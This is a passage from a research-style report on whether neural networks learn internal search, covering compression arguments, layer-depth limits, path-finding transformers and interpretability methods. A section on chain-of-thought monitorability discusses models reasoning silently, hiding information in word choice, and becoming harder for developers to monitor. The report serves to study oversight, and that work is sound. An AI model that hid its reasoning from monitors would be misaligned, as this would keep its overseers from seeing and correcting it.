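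Its main reason resembles Vendrov's. To repeat a step, a feed-forward network would need similar machinery in several layers, which the post considers a poor use of space. Networks can also represent many things at once in overlapping patterns of activation, so a layer might do better to run many compressed heuristics together. One commenter found this inconsistent, because a layer that can do so much at once may also have room for a copy of a general search, particularly one that helps with many tasks. The reply acknowledged that the argument from space is very uncertain.

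The corridor shows why mixing search with stored moves can be attractive. Five landmarks are enough to put every square within ten steps of one. Storing the next move towards each landmark from every other square takes 990 bits, a twentieth of the full table. To reach a distant goal, the network searches outwards from the goal until it meets a landmark, then follows the stored moves towards that landmark. Once the goal is within 20 steps, it searches for the goal directly. This handles all 9,900 pairs with at most 20 rounds of search per move. Without loops, the 20 rounds take 20,000 bits, so on one map the full table is still slightly smaller than the mixture. If a second map needs as many landmarks, the mixture takes 21,980 bits for both maps, and the tables take 39,600.

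The post made several predictions that could turn out to be false:

- Networks trained on small knapsack problems, which ask for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, will not rediscover the standard recursive or dynamic-programming solutions. Dynamic programming solves the problem for small limits first and builds up to larger ones.
- Networks trained to solve mazes or play chess will also use heuristics with some aspects of optimisation, and will not apply the same procedure over and over.
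- A general-purpose model such as GPT-3 will use different internal circuits for chess and Go, even though the same tree search could handle both.

A commenter disputed the knapsack prediction. They expected a network with more layers than the maximum weight to learn dynamic programming, and thought one with fewer layers might learn an approximate version. The reply was that finding the dynamic-programming algorithm would change the view taken in the post "quite a bit". Interpretability work on game-playing networks has since begun to provide evidence about the chess prediction.

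These predictions are more useful for ruling out a clean algorithm than for confirming the mixed view. Finding the same step repeated across layers would count against the post. But "heuristics that have aspects of" a search could describe both the landmark method, which searches on every move, and a network that never looks ahead, even though the two would respond very differently to a new wall.

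### Which kind of simplicity

Recent research supports the idea that neural networks tend to learn simple functions, but search can count as simple or complex depending on whether we measure description length or the amount of computation.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tested whether most weight settings that fit the training data generalise well, as Wentworth's argument about the space of weights would suggest. The networks were small image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. Checking every setting was impossible, so the paper estimated how well typical settings generalise using a random walk that steers away from levels of accuracy it has already visited often. In the base network, a typical setting that fitted 30 handwritten digits perfectly classified 28.5% of new digits correctly, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600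 training digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%.

The gap shrank in most of their comparisons, but gradient descent was still 5 to 14 percentage points ahead with 600 images. So the space of weights seems to account for more of the success as data grows, and gradient descent adds its own bias. Pakman and colleagues also describe work from 2025 by Chris Mingard and others, in which randomly chosen networks computed simple functions far more often than complex ones. None of these results distinguish a bias toward short programs from a bias toward fast ones, and recognising digits is unlikely to require search.

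Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, addresses Vendrov's crux much more directly. For looped transformers whose weights have limited precision, Musat proved that

min ‖θ‖<sub>p</sub><sup>p</sup> / δ<sup>p</sup> ~ K(f) / log<sub>2</sub> K(f).

K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes the function f, and δ is the spacing between permitted weight values. The minimum is over all networks that compute f. With p = 2, ‖θ‖<sub>p</sub><sup>p</sup> is the sum of the squared weights, which developers commonly reduce during training with weight decay. The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The logarithm appears because each non-zero weight carries information through its position as well as its value. In these networks, then, minimising the norm is nearly the same as minimising description length.

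This undercuts Vendrov's distinction between norm and description length, but it does not answer the objection about computing budgets. The proof assumes a network that can loop for as long as it needs, with memory that grows as it runs, so it does not penalise long running times. Musat also reports a partial negative result that counts against Wentworth's version of the argument. If a looped network's weights are independent and random, then as the networks get larger, either almost none of them have a small norm or almost all of them never produce any output. Small weights may therefore favour short programs even where random weights do not.

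For networks without loops, the closest result suggests the opposite. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to a running result. It relates a weighted sum of the sizes of their weights to circuit size, the number of elementary logic operations needed to approximate a function. Minimising that sum would find a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible.

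A repeated step adds to circuit size every time it runs, but to program length only once. In the grid example, counting every repetition gives 99,000 bits, while counting each step once gives 1,000. Jacot notes that minimizing circuit size is a poor substitute for minimizing program length when running time greatly exceeds description length, and a long search meets that condition.

The compression argument works only if simplicity means program length, and Musat's theorem establishes that only for looped networks. A single pass of an ordinary transformer is closer to Jacot's case, although Jacot's proof doesn't cover attention. In a single pass, search is favoured only if it replaces so many stored responses that even the unrolled search is smaller than they are. The compression argument is stronger for a model that writes out its reasoning, because this lets it repeat computation much as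 a looped network does.

Both theorems describe the best possible weights, which training may not find. Simon and colleagues say that how the biases of training shape the finished network is still an open question. Hubinger and colleagues had raised a specific version of this problem, which they called reachability. Gradient descent makes small changes that improve performance, but a search may be little use until the network can propose options, predict their results and score them. Training could therefore fail to reach a compact search even if some set of weights would implement it, whereas each heuristic can improve performance a little on its own.

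## How much search fits in a network's computation

Any search a network learns has to run on the layers it has. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero, for example, uses a transformer with 15 layers, and each layer runs once per forward pass. If each player always has 30 legal moves, looking three moves ahead, counting each player's move separately, leads to 30³ = 27,000 positions. An ordinary program can check these one after another, but 15 layers are too few for that, so if the network looks ahead, it must process many positions at once or ignore most of them.

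### Depth and width

The limit applies to steps that depend on one another. Information in a transformer only moves from each layer to the next, and NicholasKees and janus describe this as a hard cap on the number of serial steps. Suppose a search scores some positions, uses the scores to decide where to look next, and then scores the new positions. The second round of scoring has to happen in a later layer, and that layer needs its own copy of the scoring routine.

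A network can do many computations in parallel within a layer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that Leela's network has a token for each of the 64 squares and 768 numbers for each token. That makes 49,152 numbers after each layer, or fewer than two for each of the 27,000 positions. This might be enough to hold a rough score for each position, but not to represent every board in full. If the network considers only the three most promising moves at each turn, 27 lines remain, with about 1,800 numbers for each. It would need good heuristics to choose those moves, so a search that fits in one pass probably relies heavily on them.

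Fifteen layers may be enough to look three half-moves ahead. The network could work out the moves in three rounds and pass the scores back in three more, which leaves two or three layers per round. Looking ten half-moves ahead in the same way would take twenty rounds, more than the network has layers.

Sandmann and colleagues also measured how well Leela's network plays after each layer by feeding the intermediate activations directly to its output stage. Its rating was 609 after the first layer and 1,117 after the twelfth, and the last three layers raised it to 2,268. This suggests that good moves depend on a long chain of computation, though the earlier layers may hold useful results in a form the output stage can't use. The ratings therefore don't show how many steps the network needs.

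Each layer of a transformer applies the same weights to every token, so it can run a routine many times in parallel while storing it only once. The figures for the ten-by-ten grid in the previous section counted a separate update for every square, or 1,000 bits a round. A transformer with one token per square could store the update once per layer, in 10 bits. Without loops, each round would need its own layer, so 99 rounds would take 990 bits, a twentieth of the size of the table for one map, instead of 99,000. The compression argument is therefore stronger for transformers than those figures suggested, at least when the input gives each part of the problem its own token. In that case, the main obstacle is the number of rounds.

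### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer can trace a path with many more steps than it has layers by joining short routes into longer ones, as in the grid example. But with a fixed number of layers, some problems will still be too large.

Theorists usually study this with graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) joined by links (edges). Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine which vertices are connected in graphs with a diameter of up to 3<sup>L</sup>. The diameter is the largest number of edges that must be crossed to get between any two connected vertices.

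The method is equivalent to multiplying matrices. Let A be a matrix with a 1 wherever an edge joins two vertices and a 0 elsewhere, and let I be the identity matrix, which joins each vertex only to itself. The entry for vertices i and j in (A + I)<sup>m</sup> is above zero exactly when a path of at most m steps leads from i to j. In a chain of four vertices, for example, the entry for the two ends is 0 in A + I and 1 in (A + I)<sup>3</sup>. Each further cubing triples the number of steps covered, first to nine and then to 27. At one cubing per layer, five layers would be enough for the 99-step corridor, since 3<sup>5</sup> = 243.

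Transformers also need a minimum number of layers, which grows with the logarithm of the graph's size, according to work by Clayton Sanford and others cited in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024). Larger graphs therefore need only a few more layers.

These results give less reason to expect deep search in chess. A path-finding problem lists its whole graph in the input, so the network can work on stretches in the middle of a route before it has established whether the route passes through them. In chess the vertices are positions, and the input contains only the current one. Before the network can join a line of play to its continuation, it must work out the position where they meet, or a compressed version of it. It therefore can't rely on the doubling or tripling that lets a network find long paths in a graph with little computation.

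### Transformers trained to find paths

Saparov and colleagues tested whether small transformers learn to search graphs without cycles. The model received a list of one-way edges, a start vertex and a goal vertex, and had to output the next vertex on a path to the goal. This task is equivalent to a simple kind of proof search. For example, given that Alice is a mammal, that mammals are warm-blooded and that warm-blooded animals can shiver, the first step in proving that Alice can shiver is "Alice is warm-blooded".

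Random graphs made poor training data because the model rarely had to look more than one or two steps ahead. A six-layer model trained on them did badly on problems that required looking further, even at distances that had occurred in training. The researchers then generated graphs of at most 41 vertices in which heuristics didn't help and every look-ahead distance up to 20 was equally common. After 883 million examples, a model of the same size was almost perfect on new graphs of all the types they tested.

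To find out what algorithm this model had learned, they changed its attention weights one at a time, recorded which changes affected the answer, and used the results to reconstruct the computation. They analysed 2,000 new problems and found that one algorithm, which they call path-merging, explained the model's computation on almost all of them. They did not find path-merging when they ran the same analysis on an untrained network.

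In path-merging, the token for each vertex stores a set of vertices that can be reached from it. Each layer merges this set with the set stored at one of those vertices. If the token for vertex 1 records that vertex 3 is reachable, and the token for vertex 3 records vertex 5, the next layer can add vertex 5 to the first set. All the tokens do this at the same time. The distance covered can double with every layer, so six layers could in theory cover 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 steps. (The algorithm can also run backwards, storing the vertices from which each one can be reached.)

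Path-merging fits a transformer well because it does a lot of work in parallel and needs few rounds. Unlike A\*, which explores the most promising squares first, path-merging works out what is reachable from every vertex, including many irrelevant to the goal, and it never compares complete routes. It is doubtful whether this meets the 2019 definition of search. But it works for any goal in the graph, so it is a narrow version of what Wentworth calls general-purpose search. An experiment designed to detect options being considered one at a time would miss it.

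The learned algorithm was also less general than the ideal one. A model trained on look-ahead distances up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer. Saparov and colleagues found that many of the model's merges did not use the largest sets available. The model had more layers than its training problems required, so training did not favor efficient merging.

Larger graphs caused a different problem. The researchers trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell to nearly zero as the graphs grew. Eight doublings would cover 256 steps, so a lack of layers probably doesn't explain this. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, model size also had no clear effect on how much training was needed to find the solution. This looks like the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues raised, where suitable weights exist but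 gradient descent has trouble finding them. But the models were tiny, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones, or different training methods, might do better.

Jannik Brinkmann and others had already analyzed a transformer trained on this kind of problem. Sandmann and colleagues cite that 2024 analysis as evidence of learned search in a synthetic task.

Ye and colleagues give one explanation for why a transformer may learn heuristics even when it could run a general algorithm. They proved that in their simplified transformer, training graphs with a diameter of at most 3<sup>L</sup> push the model towards the matrix method, while graphs with a larger diameter push it towards a heuristic based on how many edges each vertex has. When they removed the larger-diameter graphs from the training data, both the simplified transformer and a standard one learned the exact algorithm.

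This result complicates the compression argument, which predicts that networks will learn search on hard and varied tasks. When a problem is too hard for any search within the network's capacity to solve, a rough heuristic may reduce the loss more than search would. If the result extends beyond graph connectivity, adding harder problems to the training data could make a network less likely to learn search.

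### Search across many passes

A language model can get around the cap on serial steps by writing, because each new token enters at the first layer of the next pass. Later passes can also use activations from earlier ones, but only in layers above those that produced them. So any chain of computation with more steps than the model has layers must go through the text at some point. A 15-layer model that writes 100 tokens could in principle run a chain 1,500 layers long. But each time the chain returned to the first layer, it would have to pass through a single token, and a choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits.

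Depth-first search works well under these conditions. It follows edges until it reaches a dead end, then backs up and tries another branch. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved that a two-layer transformer can do this on any directed graph if it writes down each vertex as it goes. The first layer copies the starting point of each edge onto the token for its end point. The second layer can then look for an edge from the current vertex to a vertex that isn't yet in the text.

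One layer is not enough to do this efficiently. Ma and Sojoudi measure a layer's capacity by multiplying its number of attention heads, its width and its numerical precision. On graphs with N vertices and many edges, a one-layer model needs a capacity that grows at least as fast as N², even to choose the next vertex. With two layers, capacity that grows as N log N is enough. For 1,000 vertices, ignoring constant factors, N² is a million and N log N is about ten thousand.

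The main resource the search uses is then text. Depth-first search enters each vertex at most once and backs out of it at most once, so searching the ten-by-ten grid takes at most 198 written moves.

A deeper model can do part of the search before it writes anything. Ma and Sojoudi proved that with k layers, where k is at least 3, a transformer can look

1 + 2<sup>k−3</sup>

steps ahead before each move. That is two steps with three layers, nine with six and 129 with ten. They don't claim that this always shortens the search, since a branch may be a dead end beyond the model's horizon. But it does mean that the same search can appear in the text to very different degrees. A two-layer model writes down every wrong turn, while a deeper one may reject many of them within a single pass, so a reader sees only the moves it made.

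Even a model that writes out its steps may need to search internally. Saparov and colleagues point out that if it writes only the steps of a solution, it has to look ahead at each step to avoid a wrong turn. Writing out a depth-first search reduces this need because the model can backtrack. When they trained three-layer transformers to continue written depth-first searches, the models learned the task at every graph size tested, but had more difficulty as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall. The models had similar trouble when each step was split into choosing a visited vertex and then choosing one of its unvisited neighbours.

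Theoretical results are more encouraging. Saparov and colleagues cite a result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that a transformer that writes intermediate steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer. But this doesn't show that training would find suitable weights. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search and apply it to new graphs. Their proof assumes an idealised form of gradient descent and carefully designed training examples, so it doesn't conflict with the difficulties in the experiments.

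Written reasoning also changes where a mesa-optimiser could be. Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* makes this point by distinguishing an optimiser inside one forward pass from one that forms across several linked passes. Millidge thought a powerful optimiser would be quite difficult to implement within a single pass, because the number of layers is fixed and there is no recurrence. An optimiser spread over many passes would avoid that limit, and it could hide information in its choice of words. Millidge expected this to be hard to learn from ordinary text prediction, but noted that a scratchpad is meant to pass information to later steps.

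When a model has to write out its reasoning, developers can read this chain of thought, which is a safety benefit unless the reasoning is in a hidden code. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argues that transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks because of the limits of their architecture. The argument doesn't cover easier tasks, because the model can do all the work within one pass.

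A recurrent network can search without writing out intermediate steps. A looped transformer, for example, passes its full internal state from one loop to the next instead of a single token, and that state may contain thousands of numbers. It can continue a search for as many loops as its developers allow. This is one reason researchers have looked for planning in a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

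### Reasoning that models do not write down

Recent models can do more than earlier ones without writing out their reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models get better at solving problems without a chain of thought as the base model's perplexity falls. (A base model has only learned to predict text, and perplexity measures how uncertain it is about the next token.) Some architectural changes also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they improve.

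draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. The UK government's AI Security Institute likewise reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

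The role of architecture became a practical question in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. As Hashim (2026) describes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim thinks this suggests that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

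How reassuring that is depends on the problem, because doubling the depth may more than double what a model can work out silently. A search that takes one step per layer can take twice as many steps with twice the depth, but one that can join paths gains much more. In Ma and Sojoudi's formula, going from 10 layers to 20 raises the look-ahead from 129 steps to 131,073. The gain may be smaller in practice, because few real problems list their whole graph in the prompt, and the experiments on small transformers suggest that training may not find such an efficient algorithm.

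Looping may not be the main reason for Astra's greater ability to work without a chain of thought. *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model, reports that OpenAI attributes this ability to Astra's general capability and not to recurrent depth. Extra looping also doesn't necessarily shorten a model's written reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared the Ouro models at different numbers of loops and found that the length of their reasoning stayed fairly stable on most tasks.

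None of this shows that models search more within a pass. Better prediction doesn't add serial steps. If two models have the same number of layers and no loops, and one solves more problems without writing out intermediate steps, it must be making better use of the same depth. It might do more in parallel, as in path-merging, have better heuristics, or have stored more results during training. In Millidge's terms, it could be doing more direct optimisation or better amortised optimisation, and we couldn't tell which from its score on the problems.

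## How researchers identify an algorithm inside a network

*Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) gives the example of a network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. The network might double each number and then add 2, add 1 and then double, or have memorised the four answers. Tests on new numbers could reveal memorisation, but they couldn't distinguish the other two methods, because 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) are equal for every x. According to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which borrows methods from neuroscience, neural activity alone rarely reveals an algorithm either, and some researchers recommend measuring activity and behaviour together.

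*Unboxing the Black Box* divides the tools for this work into those that only observe a network and those that change something in it. Observation can show what information a network contains, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether that information affects the output.

### Reading information out

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used most of these tools on arithmetic questions such as "226 − 68 =". They mainly studied Llama3-8B, a 32-layer language model that Meta released in 2024.

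A probe takes the activations at one point in a network and predicts some fact from them. To make one, researchers record activations on many examples for which they know the fact, then train a small model to predict it. Nikankin and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each layer and each position in the prompt, and each had to pick the right answer from 1,000 possibilities. The probes did well only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards. So the answer is available there, but a probe can't show whether the model uses that information. NicholasKees and janus give an example from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Probes could predict "king safety" from its activations, but they might have been detecting something correlated with it, such as the number of pieces on the board.

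A probe may be able to predict a model's later output even if the model isn't planning ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes a model that always writes the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, and so on. After the model has written 0 and 2, a probe could already predict that the tenth number will be 18. But the model only has to add 2 to the last number each time, so it need not represent 18 until it gets there. The probe can decode the current number, 2, from the activations and add 16.

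The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. It passes the activations after a given layer straight to the model's output stage, which returns the answer the model would give if it stopped there. The layer-by-layer ratings of Leela's chess play in the previous section came from the same idea. NicholasKees and janus say that transformers seem to find candidate answers in early layers and refine them later. But changes in the provisional answer from layer to layer don't show whether a network is trying options and rejecting them or steadily improving a single estimate, because both would produce the same readings.

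### Changing something inside

In ablation, researchers remove a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, then measure how much worse the network does. Nikankin and colleagues set every component to its average except a chosen group, called a circuit. The circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 is the model with every component set to its average and 1 is the intact model.

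A component can matter even if ablating it causes only a small drop in accuracy, because other components may be doing the same job. When the researchers removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the relevant questions fell by only 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, partly because neurons of other types still made the right answer more likely.

Activation patching is more specific, because it replaces an activation with one from a different question. The researchers ran "21 + 17 =" and saved the activations. Then they ran "226 − 68 =", replaced the activation of one component with the saved one, and checked whether the model moved from 158 towards 38. They scored the effect as

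E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ].

Here r is the original answer, r′ is the answer to the other question, and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the patch. If the patch cuts the probability of 158 from 80% to 40% and raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 5%, then E = ½ (1 + 4) = 2.5.

A component can score high without doing the calculation itself. In Llama3-8B, just a few attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) had a large effect, and each of them only copied information from one earlier position to the last position. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, then produced the answer.

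In steering, a researcher adds to a model's activations, or amplifies part of them, and sees how the output changes. This shows what a model can be made to do, which is easy to confuse with what it normally does. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that steering produced some planning in models that seldom planned far ahead without it. A failed steering attempt is also hard to interpret, because representations depend on one another. NicholasKees and janus ask whether anyone could make a network treat 2 + 2 as 5 without ruining the rest of its arithmetic.

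Feature circuits aim to describe a whole mechanism. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers first train a transcoder, a model that imitates one feed-forward layer using features that are mostly inactive on any given input:

z = f(W<sub>enc</sub>h + b<sub>enc</sub>), h̃′ = W<sub>dec</sub>z + b<sub>dec</sub>.

The vector h is the layer's input, z lists how active each feature is, and h̃′ approximates the layer's output. The matrices W and the vectors b are learned, and f is a fixed function. An algorithm then computes how much each active feature directly raises the activity of the others. The result is a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the next token. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. In one graph, a feature for "accountant" leads a model to write "an" instead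 of "a" before it names the profession.

Such a graph describes the model's computation on one prompt, so it may not show the model's general algorithm, and its accuracy depends on the transcoders and the labels. It also doesn't explain how the model computes its attention patterns. For the path-merging algorithm described earlier, that would leave out an essential step, since attention determines which vertex's set each token merges next.

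### Three studies of arithmetic

The modular-addition network mentioned at the start of this report comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It learned to place the numbers on circles and add their angles. For each number a, the network represents the sine and cosine of w<sub>k</sub>a, where w<sub>k</sub> = 2πk/113. It combines the values for the two inputs using

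cos(w<sub>k</sub>(a + b)) = cos(w<sub>k</sub>a) cos(w<sub>k</sub>b) − sin(w<sub>k</sub>a) sin(w<sub>k</sub>b)

and the matching rule for sines. Each possible answer c then gets a score that is roughly a weighted sum of cos(w<sub>k</sub>(a + b − c)) over five values of k, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which leaves 37 after subtracting 113. At c = 37 every cosine equals 1, so with equal weights the total is 5. One circle would not clearly separate 37 from every other answer, because with k = 14 alone, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. With all five circles, 45 totals only about 1.4.

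The interventions make this explanation convincing. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. The formula for the scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs.

The network also used different procedures at different times while giving the same answers. It soon memorised the training examples and got nearly all of them right. The circular method then formed gradually, between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this change as it happened, because accuracy on new sums stayed low until weight decay removed the memorised answers.

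Nanda and colleagues found similar methods in other small transformers, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that adds. But in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained to add modulo 59 can learn a different procedure. They call adding angles the "clock" algorithm and the alternative the "pizza" algorithm.

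The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both make 4, and both midpoints lie on the line through 2 and the centre. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on that line, so the network can find the sum by identifying the line. This fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors, and the network compensates by using several circles. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

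The two procedures also predict different confidence. The pizza score is

|cos(w<sub>k</sub>(a − b)/2)| cos(w<sub>k</sub>(a + b − c)),

and the clock score lacks the first factor, which shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs, and the clock formula about 75%.

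That network and a clock network both answered every sum correctly and arranged the numbers in circles, so a researcher who found only the circles could easily name the wrong algorithm. Small design changes could change which algorithm a network learned. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the clock, though wider networks needed more attention to do so. Only about a third of the one-layer networks formed clean circles. The rest arranged the numbers in other ways, including lines and three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

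Nikankin and colleagues found a much less tidy mechanism in Llama3-8B, which had learned arithmetic from ordinary text. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to explain most of the model's performance. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Another might respond to even numbers.

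A few such rules can together identify an answer. Suppose one neuron favours numbers from 150 to 180, a second favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three. This resembles the search over constraints described earlier, except that training fixes every rule and no result determines what the network tries next.

The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". They found similar results in Llama3-70B, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They also tested copies of Pythia saved during training, and in every copy, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. So the rules did not replace an earlier algorithm at any point after the first 23,000 of 143,000 training steps.

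This is good evidence about how those models do short sums without written working, but it doesn't establish how the far stronger models of 2026 do arithmetic. The models studied read a number like 226 as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model reading each digit separately might learn something closer to the column method taught in schools.

### Many explanations for one network

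Researchers call the circular method an algorithm and the other a bag of heuristics, although both add up many small contributions. To decide whether a network implements an algorithm, they usually test whether parts of the network correspond to the algorithm's steps and respond to interventions as those steps would. This correspondence is called causal abstraction.

Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and answers yes only if both pairs match or neither does. For A, A, B, C, only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. If some part of the network stores whether the first pair matches, a researcher can replace its contents with those from an input whose first two items differ. Neither pair then counts as matching, so the answer should change to yes. The proportion of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's is called interchange intervention accuracy.

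Several incompatible explanations of the same network can get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, each with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations. They also used causal alignment to test two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings onto the network, including some for each algorithm.

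The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logical functions reduced the number, but only up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some differences between explanations matter little for judging risk. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different neurons, but people who want to predict the network's behaviour may not care which neurons it uses. The researchers accept that someone could settle for any explanation that predicts and controls the network. The problem is harder when two explanations give the same predictions for every input tested but different predictions for new ones.

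To test whether a network uses an algorithm, researchers need a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved more generally that if this map can be as complicated as researchers like, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof relies on a few assumptions, mainly that every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all the inputs. The map can then recover the input, compute the algorithm's next step itself, and produce activations that make the network give the required answer.

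Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, even with networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete a sentence in which two people find something and one of them gives it to the other. Using a flexible map, they aligned an algorithm for this task with language models whose weights were still random, and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. They scored the maps on examples held out from training, so memorising particular swaps can't fully explain the accuracy. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

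Researchers could therefore allow only linear maps, but they would miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. Even linear maps can mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes some that link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network a variable is.

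Some mechanistic findings are still useful despite these results, but a high score needs a control, such as running the same analysis on an untrained network. Saparov and colleagues ran a check of this kind, which makes their path-merging result more credible. Nanda and colleagues used a different safeguard: they specified a formula before running the ablations, so a flexible map could not account for their result.

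### Stricter criteria

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that a network may, in a precise sense, implement all the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues can fit to it, but denies that they all explain much. People usually want to know what a system would do in situations they have not observed, so a useful algorithm should apply to every instance of the task, not only those used to fit the map.

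Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, proposes representing an algorithm as a finite graph of operations. A program implements the algorithm if its steps follow the graph, so one program can implement several algorithms without contradiction. For example, Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 by dividing 48 by 18, which leaves a remainder of 12, and then 18 by 12, which leaves 6. Since 6 divides 12, the method stops there and the answer is 6. A more detailed version finds each remainder by repeated subtraction. Any program that follows the detailed version also follows the general one, but a program that follows the general one may find remainders another way. Some explanations of a network that seem to conflict may likewise differ only in their level of detail. The clock and the pizza do conflict, because neither is a more detailed version of the other.

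Researchers could also require an algorithm to be a succinct description of what the network does. The circular method would easily qualify. A list of rules for 3,200 neurons per operation is much less succinct, although still far shorter than a list of the model's weights. The requirement would exclude the maps that fit random networks, if the map's length counts as part of the description. The compression argument gives some reason to expect trained networks to have short descriptions. But Méloux and colleagues are sceptical that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations. In their experiments it could not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a rival.

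Morrison would instead look at how quickly a network learns related tasks. This can separate 2x + 2 from 2(x + 1), which the parts-based test has trouble with because a linear probe that can find 2x can find x + 1 just as well, since each is a linear function of the other. The two algorithms need different changes to learn a new task. To compute 4x + 2, a network that doubles and then adds 2 has to change only one number, while a network that adds 1 and then doubles has to change both, to reach 4(x + ½). To compute 4x + 4, the first network has to change both numbers and the second only one. A network that memorised four answers has to change all four for either task.

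Morrison trained two networks with the same design but different random starting weights to compute 2x + 2, then retrained each on six related functions. One learned functions like 4x + 4 faster and the other learned functions like 4x + 2 faster, so, judged by retraining speed, they had learned different algorithms.

The same idea could help identify learned search. If a network has a retargetable search, it should quickly learn to reach a new exit from a maze, because only the target has to change. A network that stored a move for every square would have to relearn most of them. Fast learning would be suggestive evidence at best, since a network with good general heuristics about walls and corridors might also learn quickly. Learning speed also depends on the training method and data, so under Morrison's definition the algorithm does too. Morrison accepts this, but it is a problem for anyone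 who wants to know what a finished model will do without further training.

### Why finding nothing proves little

An experiment often tests a narrower claim than the one researchers care about. NicholasKees and janus give the example of using linear probes to find out whether a network generates candidate solutions. This only tests whether the network generates them in a form that linear probes can detect.

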